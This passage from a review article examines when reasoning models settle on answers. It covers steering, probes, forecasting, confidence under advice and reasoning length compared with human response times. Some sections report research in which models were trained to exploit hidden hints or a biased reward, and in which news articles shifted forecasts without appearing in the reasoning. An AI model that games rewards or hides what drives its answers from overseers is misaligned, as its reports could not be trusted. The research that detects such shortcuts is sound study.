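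Results from the tool experiment suggest that the reasoning helped determine the action. With Qwen3-4B's reasoning turned off, steering at the highest strength on When2Call suppressed only 18% of tool calls and induced 29%, compared with 49% and 62% with reasoning on. If steering had simply reversed a decision made at the prompt, the reasoning should have made little difference. Steering may have had more effect with reasoning on because a longer response gives the vector more tokens to act on.

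The runs that flipped had also contained more reasoning before any steering. This was true in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, though the difference was negligible in one. For example, when Qwen3-4B was steered toward tool calls on When2Call, the runs in which steering induced a call had averaged 420 tokens, and those in which it did not had averaged 158. Steering may have worked mainly on requests for which the right action was less clear.

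The choice of layer matters too. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared reading and steering in three models that process text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions, steered the models towards emotions such as joy, and used a separate classifier to measure the tone of the resulting text. With the layers numbered from 0, the best ones were:

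| Model | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28 layers) | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32 layers) | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36 layers) | 10 | 19 |

In the Qwen model, steering towards joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as steering with a random vector. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and steering at four middle layers together raised it by 0.55. The 26-fold difference that the paper emphasises compares four layers with one. The difference between single layers is about sevenfold, and neither ratio is precise because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero. In MiniCPM, steering at four layers had no clear effect on joy, so it is unclear which layer is best for steering that model.

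Logit lens results suggest a possible explanation. In the Qwen model, the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 predictions at layer 23. Wang and colleagues propose that by layer 27 the next token is almost determined, so intervening there is too late. Information can be easiest to read in late layers, where little computation remains for it to influence.

This result concerns emotional tone and may not carry over to choices between answers. If it does, Cox and colleagues may have underestimated the influence of the early signal, because they steered at the layer that was best for reading it. The choice of layer could also help explain their results with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model. Their probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for anachronisms, but steering changed answers no more often than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what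 they write. Steering may also be unsuited to this model because it sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the model out of their steering tests for that reason.

### Obvious actions and harder ones

The prompt alone may make the right action obvious. If a user asks to play a song and the only tool is a volume control, a person reading the prompt can predict that a sensible model won't call the tool. Some When2Call prompts list no tools. A probe that succeeds on such prompts may have detected that the request and the tools don't match, and the main analysis in the tool study had no text-only baseline to measure how much this contributes to the probe's success. Features of a prompt can also predict how a model will reason. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that Mirtaheri and Belkin used activations from before generation to detect when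 a hint would lead a model to reason towards the hinted answer. Their method did at least as well as monitors that read the whole chain of thought.

Mendi and Bent had a model decide whether to speak or stay silent in a conversation, where the right action was less obvious. Their full data mixed "speak" cases from purpose-built scenarios with "silent" cases from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could score well just by telling the two sources apart. When they reduced this problem by comparing conversations of the same kind, their probe did little better than a text-only baseline until late in the reasoning. BFCL has a similar weakness to the full data, because the requests that call for a tool come from one set and those that don't come from another.

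Before the reasoning began, a probe could identify which of five kinds of help the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition, with 50.6% accuracy, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 33.5%. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model identifies the situation from the prompt and uses its reasoning to work out how to respond.

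Without reasoning, the same model spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. Interrupting its reasoning could therefore change its decision simply by making it more likely to speak. To control for this, Mendi and Bent compared reasoning cut off halfway with neutral filler text. The filler changed 40.3% of decisions and the half-finished reasoning changed 27.7%, so the content of the first half preserved some of the original decisions.

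The late decision may be specific to this setting. The main results came from short, reconstructed conversations. In complete conversations, the probe did modestly better than the text-only baseline before any reasoning, though much worse than it did at the end of reasoning.

### Forecasts with and without reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues studied models trained to forecast events from news articles. The questions had short open answers, such as the name of a court or a stadium, and the model also stated its confidence. They forced a 32-billion-parameter forecaster to answer before reasoning and compared the result with its most common answer over ten runs with reasoning, to find out what the reasoning contributed.

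Forecasts made with and without reasoning matched on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets from another source. Stated confidence was also similar, with a correlation of 0.90 on the main set. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins.

Based on the match rates, the reasoning could change a third or more of the answers, but some mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs. Even with full reasoning, a smaller forecaster from the same family gave its most common answer to a question at most 66% of the time, and this rate varied with the temperature.

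A small gain in accuracy is also weak evidence that answers stayed the same. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of those cases, left it unchanged in 72%, and apparently led to a different wrong answer in the remaining 24%. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect accuracy, but they mean that the answer wasn't fixed before reasoning began.

Sarfati and colleagues used the model's immediate answers to decide when to skip the reasoning. They trained a classifier on how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers. When the classifier's score was high enough, the model answered immediately. This cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

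A separate experiment on the 8-billion-parameter forecaster removed one news article at a time from the prompt and checked whether the forecast and the reasoning changed together. Of 1,303 removals, 460 shifted the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt.

This suggests that an article can influence a forecast without leaving a trace in the reasoning, but the measure is crude. It compared overlapping words and strings of characters, so it could miss a change in one decisive sentence. Each probability was also an average of only three runs, so some shifts of 5 points could have occurred by chance.

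The activations indicated the change better. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to estimate whether a forecast would prove correct. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. Across all removals and a further test with misleading articles, the figure was 83.6%.

In a further test, the researchers added one fabricated article to each of 489 prompts. The model accepted the false evidence and cited the article on 81.2% of questions, and accepted it without mentioning the article on 2.5%.

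## How does confidence shift when the prompt or the written reasoning is changed?

If a model has settled on an answer, new text should move its preference less than the same text would have earlier. Resistance to change is therefore another measure of commitment. It is stricter than commitment time, which shows only that a preference lasts when nobody interferes. In some experiments, adding a single sentence reversed preferences that looked settled. But the size of the shift also depends on other things, such as how much weight the model gives to advice.

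Confidence alone accounts for some resistance. Suppose a model choosing between B and C on the train question gives B a probability of 0.8, then learns that an adviser who is right 70% of the time chose C. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, says that opposing advice from an adviser with accuracy a should change the odds on B to

new odds = old odds × (1 − a) / a

The odds of B fall from 4 to about 1.7, a probability of 0.63, so the model keeps B. If B had started at a probability of 0.6, it would have dropped to 0.39 and the model would have switched. The advice reduces the odds by the same factor in both cases. Measuring resistance therefore adds information to a confidence reading only when a preference moves less, or more, than its starting level predicts.

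### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers measure confidence by the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, by the share of repeated samples that agree, or by the model's own statement, such as "90% sure". For a one-letter answer, the first two should roughly match, since a model that gives B a probability of 0.8 will write B in about eight of ten samples. They can differ if the model reasons before answering in each sample. The model's stated confidence is additional text about the answer and may not match either measure.

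Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model later received its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Option probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. But confidence stated on a ten-level verbal scale predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for option probabilities.

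A model that withheld every answer it rated below some threshold could produce this pattern even if its ratings were genuine estimates of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right.

### Seeing the first answer

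In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to advice. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". They also showed it an answer from a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This answer agreed with the first, disagreed with it, or was blanked out.

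They took confidence from the option probabilities, rescaled to match how often the model was right, and compared the final confidence in the first answer with what Bayes' rule would give:

| First answer | Advice | Answers changed | Confidence above or below the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | None | about 12% | +0.001 |
| Hidden | Agreeing | close to 0% | +0.051 |
| Hidden | Opposing | 85.0% | −0.300 |
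| Shown | None | 0% | +0.210 |
| Shown | Agreeing | 0% | +0.090 |
| Shown | Opposing | 39.2% | +0.086 |

(The 12% follows from the 32.5% average across the three hidden conditions.)

Showing the model its first answer more than halved how often it changed that answer when given opposing advice. With no advice, seeing the answer raised the model's confidence by about 0.21, although it had no new information about the city. Only the text carries over from one turn to the next, so the extra resistance comes from reading the answer, not from a decision stored elsewhere. Similarly, once the model has written a tentative answer in a chain of thought, it may resist changing it partly because that answer is now in its context.

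Opposing advice changed the model's confidence too much. With the first answer hidden, the change was 2.58 times the ideal amount, compared with 1.1 times for agreeing advice. In the train example, a change that large would lower confidence in B from 0.8 to about 0.37 instead of 0.63, and the model would switch answers. The exact ratio deserves caution because it becomes very large when the ideal change is close to zero and is undefined when the adviser's accuracy is 50%.

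GPT-4o tended to stick with a visible answer and overreact to opposing advice. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

### Deference, information or an unfinished decision

When a user replies "I think it's C" and the model switches its answer, it may have been undecided, treated the reply as evidence, or simply deferred to the user. The conditions in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment help separate these explanations.

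In the baseline condition, the answer was hidden and the advice was blank. About 12% of answers still changed because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt, so only changes above that rate can be attributed to the advice.

Varying the adviser's stated accuracy tests whether the model treats advice as evidence. An ideal reasoner would switch whenever the adviser's accuracy was higher than its own confidence. With the first answer hidden, the model switched at much higher levels of confidence:

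| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal reasoner switches below a confidence of | Model switched at least half the time below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The model took the adviser's stated accuracy into account, but it also followed advice that was no better than a coin toss. Deference explains this better than indecision, because a rescaled confidence of 0.77 corresponds to a raw probability of about 98%, and the model would rarely have changed such an answer by chance. The model may instead have believed that the adviser was more accurate than the prompt said. Attributing the same answer to a random number generator would help to distinguish deference from this belief.

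A further control tested whether the model was just copying the visible answer. The task was to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still using the question.

None of these conditions varied the point at which the model's reasoning was interrupted. To show that a decision was unfinished, a researcher would need to insert the same text at several points in the reasoning and find that its effect shrank at later points by more than rising confidence could explain.

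### Changing the reasoning partway through

Okcu and colleagues came closer to this test with gpt-oss-20b, the model that steered through a grid. It reasoned for a median of 1,480 tokens per move, and its preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through. In the 753 decisions where a concluding sentence named the move, the preference had settled a median of 523 tokens before that sentence.

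The model committed to a move before stating its conclusion, but usually not before first mentioning a possible move. That first mention came at a median of 30% of the way through the reasoning, and the model committed before it in only 37.0% of decisions. The model's starting bias also affected the timing. When the final move was "right", it had an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning, compared with 0.14 when the final move was "up" or "down". Decisions to go right settled at a median of 39% of the way through the reasoning, and decisions to go down at 61%.

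To test resistance, Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence at 240 points in the reasoning. It was written as the model's own second thought, and said that another look at the grid showed the second-choice move to be correct. They then forced an answer. These are the results for the 201 cases in which the suggested move was not the one the model eventually made:

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Forced move switched to the suggestion |
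|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect did not come simply from adding text. A sentence supporting the move the model currently preferred raised that move's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989.

Even in the most confident group, 25 of 40 preferences changed. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model was still deciding, because the sentence was presented as new evidence from the grid and the model had to answer immediately, without checking it. The model may also have just repeated the last move named. A sentence that named the second-choice move to reject it would have tested for this.

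Resistance to switching grew with confidence, but confidence also grows as the reasoning proceeds. The correlation between confidence and switching shrank from −0.421 to −0.175 after the researchers accounted for position in the reasoning. They grouped the insertions by probability, not by whether the preference had already stopped changing, so the results don't show whether commitment itself adds resistance.

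Another test combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from a second decision that ended in a different move. The forced answer mostly followed the transplanted reasoning. The move from that reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the prompt's original move. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced move in only 5.8% of cases.

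The early part of the reasoning mostly describes the grid, so a transplant also gives the model false information about where it is. Following the transplanted reasoning could be a sensible response to that information. The effect was surprisingly strong even when the transplant contained only the first tenth of the reasoning. In ordinary runs, the eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 over that part, so the transplanted cases may not have been typical.

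Changing activations had much less effect than changing text. Okcu and colleagues edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a classifier could estimate how decisive the model was. Steering towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector. Replacing the whole 12-token state with one from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. As with the steering experiments in the previous section, the weak results may reflect the choice of layer or vector. Comparing these edits with text changes is also uneven, because inserted text affects every layer and the edits did not.

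### Preferences that change without new beliefs

A preference might change because the model has corrected a mistake about its surroundings. To check, Okcu and colleagues asked the model at many points whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. At least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of the 682 changes of preferred move. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. The questions covered only the immediate surroundings, so a change in the planned route could have gone unnoticed.

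The researchers also measured how well each move fitted what the activations implied about the grid:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

If the activations imply that going up is worth 4 and going right is worth 2.5, a model that goes right has a gap of 1.5. The average gap fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it, even though the accuracy of a probe for the model's exact location fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can help the model act on the information it has without making its representation of the grid more accurate.

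The values are a weak point. The researchers inferred them from the model's own choices, using one formula for moves made with reasoning and another for moves made without it. The formulas correctly predicted only 45.2% and 29.2% of new moves, respectively, while guessing among four moves would give 25%. Some of the fall in the gap may therefore come from a better-fitting formula.

### Premature confidence

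Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, argue that confidence which is high from the start is a sign of poor reasoning. They cut each chain of thought at eleven evenly spaced points, forced several answers at each, and recorded the share that matched the eventual answer. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently confidence rises:

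ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of readings, and d is the difference between a reading's place in the sequence and its rank by confidence. A value of 1 means that every reading is higher than the one before. Runs below a cut-off, such as 0.50, count as prematurely confident. Here are three invented runs with five readings each:

| Run | Confidence at successive points | ρ | Label at a cut-off of 0.50 |
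|---|---|---|---|
| Builds steadily | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.80, 1.00 | 1.0 | Progressive |
| High throughout | 0.90, 0.96, 0.92, 0.94, 0.98 | 0.7 | Progressive |
| Low throughout | 0.10, 0.40, 0.20, 0.00, 0.30 | 0.0 | Premature |

The last two labels are the opposite of what the names suggest, because the measure uses only the order of the readings, not their level.

In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 467 + 524 − 55 = 936. Among 100 runs, 37.3% of the prematurely confident ones contained a logical shortcut, compared with 11.8% of the others. But for this task, Gai and colleagues measured agreement with the correct answer instead of the model's eventual answer. A model that never got near a solution would therefore have low, erratic readings and count as prematurely confident, and its reasoning would probably contain errors too.

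The groups were also very unequal in size, with 83 premature runs and 17 progressive ones, so the 11.8% is two runs. Among runs with correct answers, the rates were 13.3% and 6.2%, and the 6.2% is a single run.

Four other question sets provide better evidence because the researchers did use the eventual answer for them. At a cut-off of 0.4, premature runs had more flaws on all four. The difference was large for everyday knowledge (0.47 flaws per run against 0.17), moderate for legal reasoning (5.84 against 4.36), and small for GPQA (2.78 against 2.50) and long puzzles such as murder mysteries (1.14 against 1.05).

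Another model, o3-mini, identified the flaws, but one of the paper's examples raises doubts about its judgement. The question asked which idea a man would *not* like. The reasoning said he would probably favour option D, and the model chose A. Gai and colleagues present this as contradicting the reasoning, but rejecting an option he would like is consistent with the question.

The researchers also trained models with a penalty for early confidence and a reward for late confidence. On harder Countdown puzzles, accuracy rose from 19.1% to 61.1%. Part of the gain came from giving credit to wrong answers that came close to a solution along the way. When the researchers applied the new reward only to correct answers, the gain was 24 percentage points.

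### A shortcut or an easy question?

Early confidence could mean that a question is easy. *Reasoning Theater* found it mostly on questions that test recall, where there may be nothing wrong with the reasoning. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* partly tests this by comparing questions that a model could solve by itself with ones it could not.

The study gave small models three kinds of shortcut on mathematics problems. In one, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured the correct answer. In another, the question's number was secretly the answer, and training taught the model to exploit this. In the third, training rewarded any answer divisible by 5. For the first two, a run counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. For the third, it counted if the answer earned the reward but was wrong.

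The researchers forced an answer after every reasoning step and used the area under the confidence curve to detect shortcuts, so a run scored highly if confidence was high from early on. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-3B with different measures of confidence:

| Measure of confidence | Professor's hint | Hidden hint | Biased reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
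| Agreement among 8 samples | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Model's own statement | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| Concentration of next-token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |

Measuring the probability of the correct answer failed with the biased reward because the model was heading for a wrong answer, which kept that probability low. Stated confidence was worse than guessing in two of the three settings. Repeated sampling worked in all three settings but took about ten times as long as the last measure, which needs only one reading per step.

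With both kinds of hint, early confidence was higher on the problems that the model got wrong without help than on those it could solve unaided. Difficulty alone can't explain this, since easier questions should then have produced higher early confidence. But a hint makes a hard question easy by supplying the answer, so early confidence may show only that an answer is available early, whether from a hint, from memory or from a quick calculation.

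The study also included only challenging problems, so it doesn't show how often the method would flag a question that was easy for the model and that it answered properly.

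## Do models take longer where people take longer?

Psychologists often use response times to measure how hard a decision is, and several studies now compare people's times with the length of models' reasoning. Models tend to produce more reasoning tokens on questions that take people longer. The match is close for averages over whole types of question but much looser for single questions. Both measures also include any time or tokens spent checking an answer after reaching it, so neither shows when the decision was made.

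### Calculating the match

For each question, researchers average the time people took and count the reasoning tokens a model wrote. Both measures usually include a few very large values, so researchers take logarithms, which make a rise from 4 to 8 seconds count the same as one from 16 to 32. They then calculate Pearson's correlation, where x is the log of the token count and y the log of the time:

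r = sum of (x − mean x)(y − mean y) / √[sum of (x − mean x)² × sum of (y − mean y)²]

Here are four invented questions, with logarithms to base 2:

| Question | Tokens | Seconds | x, minus its mean | y, minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 16 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 400 | 8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 800 | 32 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The products in the top line add up to 4, and each sum of squares is 5, so r is 4/5, or 0.8. Questions 2 and 3 are in the opposite order for people and the model, which keeps r below 1.

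This is an item-level correlation, because each point is one question. For a task-level correlation, researchers average all the questions of one type and use one point per task. The two correlations can be completely different. If people and models both spend far longer on logic puzzles than on sums, the task averages will correlate even if, among the puzzles, people's times don't predict models' times.

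### Seven kinds of problem

The study that started this line of research is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues. They gave people and DeepSeek-R1 the same problems from seven tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, and Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, both reused these tasks and describe the human data:

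| Task | Questions | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words (two tasks) | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic: judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning, such as ordering items from paired comparisons | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning about causes in short scenarios | 144 | 58 |
| ARC: finding the rule that transforms coloured grids | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

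Within tasks, the correlation between token counts and people's response times averaged 0.57, and Davidson gives the range as 0.34 to 0.89. Across the seven task averages, the correlation was 0.97. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort and ARC the most for both people and models. Five other open reasoning models gave similar results.

A correlation of 0.57 means that differences in token count account for about a third of the variation in response times (0.57² is 0.32). The correlation of 0.97 is much higher, but it is calculated from only seven points, and the tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty. For example, an ARC puzzle contains several grids, while a sum fits on one line.

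### Controlling for question length

People's response times include the time spent reading the question. A model reads the prompt without writing any reasoning tokens, but it may then restate the question or go through its details. A longer question can therefore increase both people's response times and the model's reasoning token count, even if it is no harder.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, measured how large this problem can be. In an online experiment, 120 people read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained how one led to the other. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair and ends up having to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Across 160 items, item length correlated with response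 time at 0.669.

A partial correlation removes the part of the match that length can explain:

partial r = (r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Here r is the correlation between tokens and times, a is the correlation between length and tokens, and b is the correlation between length and times. Suppose r and a are both 0.5, and b is 0.669, as in Arthur's data. Length alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.669, or about 0.33, and the partial correlation is only 0.26. If longer stories are harder to reason about, the correction removes too much, because it takes out some of the effect of difficulty along with the effect of reading.

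After this correction, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.229 for Qwen3-32B to 0.552 for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't trained to reason at length but was told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.197. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, had one of 0.327, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even a perfect model of human difficulty could not reach 1, because the human averages are noisy. Researchers estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, by repeatedly splitting the participants into two halves and checking how well the halves' average times agree. Arthur estimated that at most 86% of the variation could be explained. The best model's token counts explained about 30%, roughly a third of that limit.

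A model's token counts are noisy too. Arthur's main results used one run per question at temperature 0. When Arthur averaged 25 runs at temperature 1, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b, from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.32 to 0.37 for DeepSeek-R1, though the last gain could be due to chance. Averaging and temperature changed together, so their separate effects are unknown, but averaging alone should help.

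Arthur chose these stories because nothing in their form marks an item as hard, whereas an unusual arrangement of "some" and "not" can mark a syllogism as hard. So a model can't have just learned to write more when it sees a difficult form. But many of the hard items may just have been ambiguous. On items where at least three-quarters of the models chose the wrong event, people were right only 48.7% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

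### Judgements without a correct answer

Davidson varied the difficulty directly instead of inferring it from how long people took. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice should be easy when one post contains a much more offensive slur than the other, and hard when both contain the same slur. The first version of the study, *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025), tested three models, and the November 2026 version tests six.

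With the same slur in both posts, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. The correlation between people's times and token counts depended on how much Davidson averaged:

| Decisions grouped by | Number of groups | Correlation, lowest and highest model | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not grouped | – | 0.15 to 0.19 | – |
| Slurs, topics and users' identities | 4,284 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
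| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs | 28 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

We should expect a low correlation for single decisions, because only one person judged each pair, and that person may have been distracted or a slow reader. Davidson estimated that the main effects of everything varied in the posts could predict single response times with a correlation of only about 0.26.

Averaging alone doesn't create the match. When Davidson put the pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed at 0.14 to 0.19. The match also doesn't depend entirely on the contrast between identical and different slurs, since the correlations were still 0.72 to 0.88 without the identical pairs. The results therefore support a claim about kinds of decision, but they give much weaker grounds for predicting how long a person would spend on a particular pair of posts.

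A high correlation can also hide a large difference in scale. People took 26% longer when one post was homophobic and the other racist than when a racist post appeared beside one without a slur. Between the same conditions, Grok 4's token count rose more than tenfold. In five of the six models, token counts fell roughly into two clusters, one short and one long, whereas people's times formed a single cluster.

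The match can fail when people and models find different things difficult. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, gave models the questions from two experiments that Gatti and colleagues had run with Italian speakers. In the first, people chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer in meaning to a real one, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In the second, they matched an invented word to one of two real words. In neither experiment was the number of reasoning tokens that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used consistently related to how difficult people found the questions. People seem to rely on the associations of letter groups within a word, while a model receives the word already split into tokens, often at different places. Each experiment had only 50 items, so the study could have missed a weak correlation.

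### Does the match depend on effort?

Hu and Wang tested whether the match between token counts and human times depended on the verbosity setting. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on all the original tasks except ARC. Item-level correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly changed with effort. The task-level correlations were 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892.

They compared the effort levels using Bayes factors, which are ratios of how likely the data are under one hypothesis to how likely they are under another. The data were about 2.3 to 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference to the match as if it did. By the usual convention, a ratio of at least 3 counts as moderate evidence, so the test was inconclusive.

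A larger problem is that the effort setting barely changed the length of the reasoning. On arithmetic, the average token count was about the same at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang acknowledge in their methods that an unchanged match would be uninformative in that case, yet they treat it as evidence that training fixes how models distribute their effort. The setting had a larger effect in Datta and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, where gpt-oss-20b wrote about twice as much after its last change of answer at high effort as at medium.

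Their arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of sum, such as adding two numbers or three, or adding with and without carrying a digit. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. A sum with three numbers is longer to write out, but carrying need not make the question much longer. People were reliably slower at carrying when the sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. This is suggestive, but a clear effect in one format and an unclear one in the other doesn't establish that the two formats differ.

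### Layers instead of tokens

A model that answers without written reasoning can still settle on its answer at an earlier or later layer. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, studied this in 20 models and six domains: recalling capital cities, recognising them, classifying animals, resolving gender cues, judging syllogisms and recognising objects in distorted images. They compared the results with human behaviour in every domain except gender cues, for which they had no human data.

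They used the logit lens to follow the log-odds of the correct answer over a tempting wrong one. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much larger. Two measures describe the path through the layers. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead. "Change of mind" is the size of the largest lead the wrong answer held, minus any lead it still has at the end. Suppose the log-odds at five layers are −1, −3, 0.5, 1 and 2. Time to decision is layer 3, and change of mind is 3. (The printed formula for time to decision asks for the last layer that qualifies, which would always be the final one, but the description in words makes the meaning clear.)

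Models generally took more layers to reach an answer on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Their preference between the answers usually shifted more too, except on gender cues and syllogisms. In the capitals task, a medium-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and then switched to the correct one. GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the correct one.

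Word frequency could explain why "Chicago" comes first, so this may not be comparable to a person who thinks of Chicago first and then corrects the mistake. "Chicago" is probably the more common word in the training data, and Gupta and colleagues found that early layers favour common words. The tuned lens gave similar results where one was available, but that doesn't rule out word frequency, because Gupta and colleagues' finding also came from the tuned lens.

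The researchers then tested whether the path through the layers helps predict human accuracy, response times, typing corrections and mouse movements. Their baseline statistical model contained four measures from the final layer: the spread of the probabilities and the correct answer's rank, log-probability and log-odds. They added one layer measure at a time and calculated a Bayes factor for the improvement.

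The layer measure improved the prediction in many combinations of model, task and human measure, but explained almost nothing in many others. Bayes factors also measure the strength of the evidence for an improvement rather than its size, so these results don't show how much layers add in general. Larger models were not consistently better predictors. They tended to explain more of the variation in people's behaviour on capitals recognition and syllogisms, but they explained less on animals.

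Reading times suggest that the most useful layer for predicting them depends on the reading task. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to calculate surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, at every layer. They compared reading times for the same stories in self-paced reading, where people press a button to see each word, and in the Maze task, where they choose which of two words continues the sentence.

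| Layers used | Improvement in predicting self-paced reading | Improvement in predicting the Maze task |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 23.59 | 1.63 |
| Last fifth | 7.11 | 31.81 |

The figures measure how much surprisal improves the fit of a statistical model, so higher is better. Later layers fit the slower task, which requires a choice, better, but on another set of sentences they also fit self-paced reading better. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) found that whole activations from early layers predicted the first moments of reading better than surprisal did in English, but often not in Greek, Hebrew, Russian or Turkish.

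### Shared difficulty or a shared process?

The times that people and models take could correlate even if their methods differ. Suppose one person multiplies numbers by long multiplication and another by repeated addition. Both need more time for larger numbers, so their times will correlate.

Hu and Wang summarise three criticisms of the original study, all published in the same journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in 2026. Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car, arguing that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism. Vankov and colleagues argued that models may have learned how much to write for each kind of problem instead of adjusting their effort to the individual problem. They pointed to long reasoning for questions such as 2 + 2, and found that changing gpt-oss-120b's effort setting barely affected accuracy in five of six tasks. Yueqing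 Hu, who also co-wrote the effort study, argued that the reasoning tokens may help the model produce its next words without recording the computation behind its answer.

In their replies, de Varda and colleagues largely accept Dujmović's point about mechanisms. They argue that the match is an empirical regularity that needs explaining, and that the length of reasoning text can follow human effort even if the text is not a faithful record of the model's reasoning. This is a narrower claim than saying that models think like people. De Varda and Fedorenko told MIT News that they still want to know whether models represent information the way the brain does.

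The objection about verbosity applies only if a model adds proportionally more text on questions that take people longer, as when it restates a long question. Doubling the length of the reasoning on every question would not change the correlation, because it adds the same amount to every logarithm. Arthur's control for length directly addresses the case of restated questions. Davidson's posts were all of similar length, and the task had no correct answers for training to reward. Davidson concedes that models may still have learned a general habit of writing more about close comparisons. That habit would produce a real match with human difficulty, even if the extra text were not needed to reach the decision.

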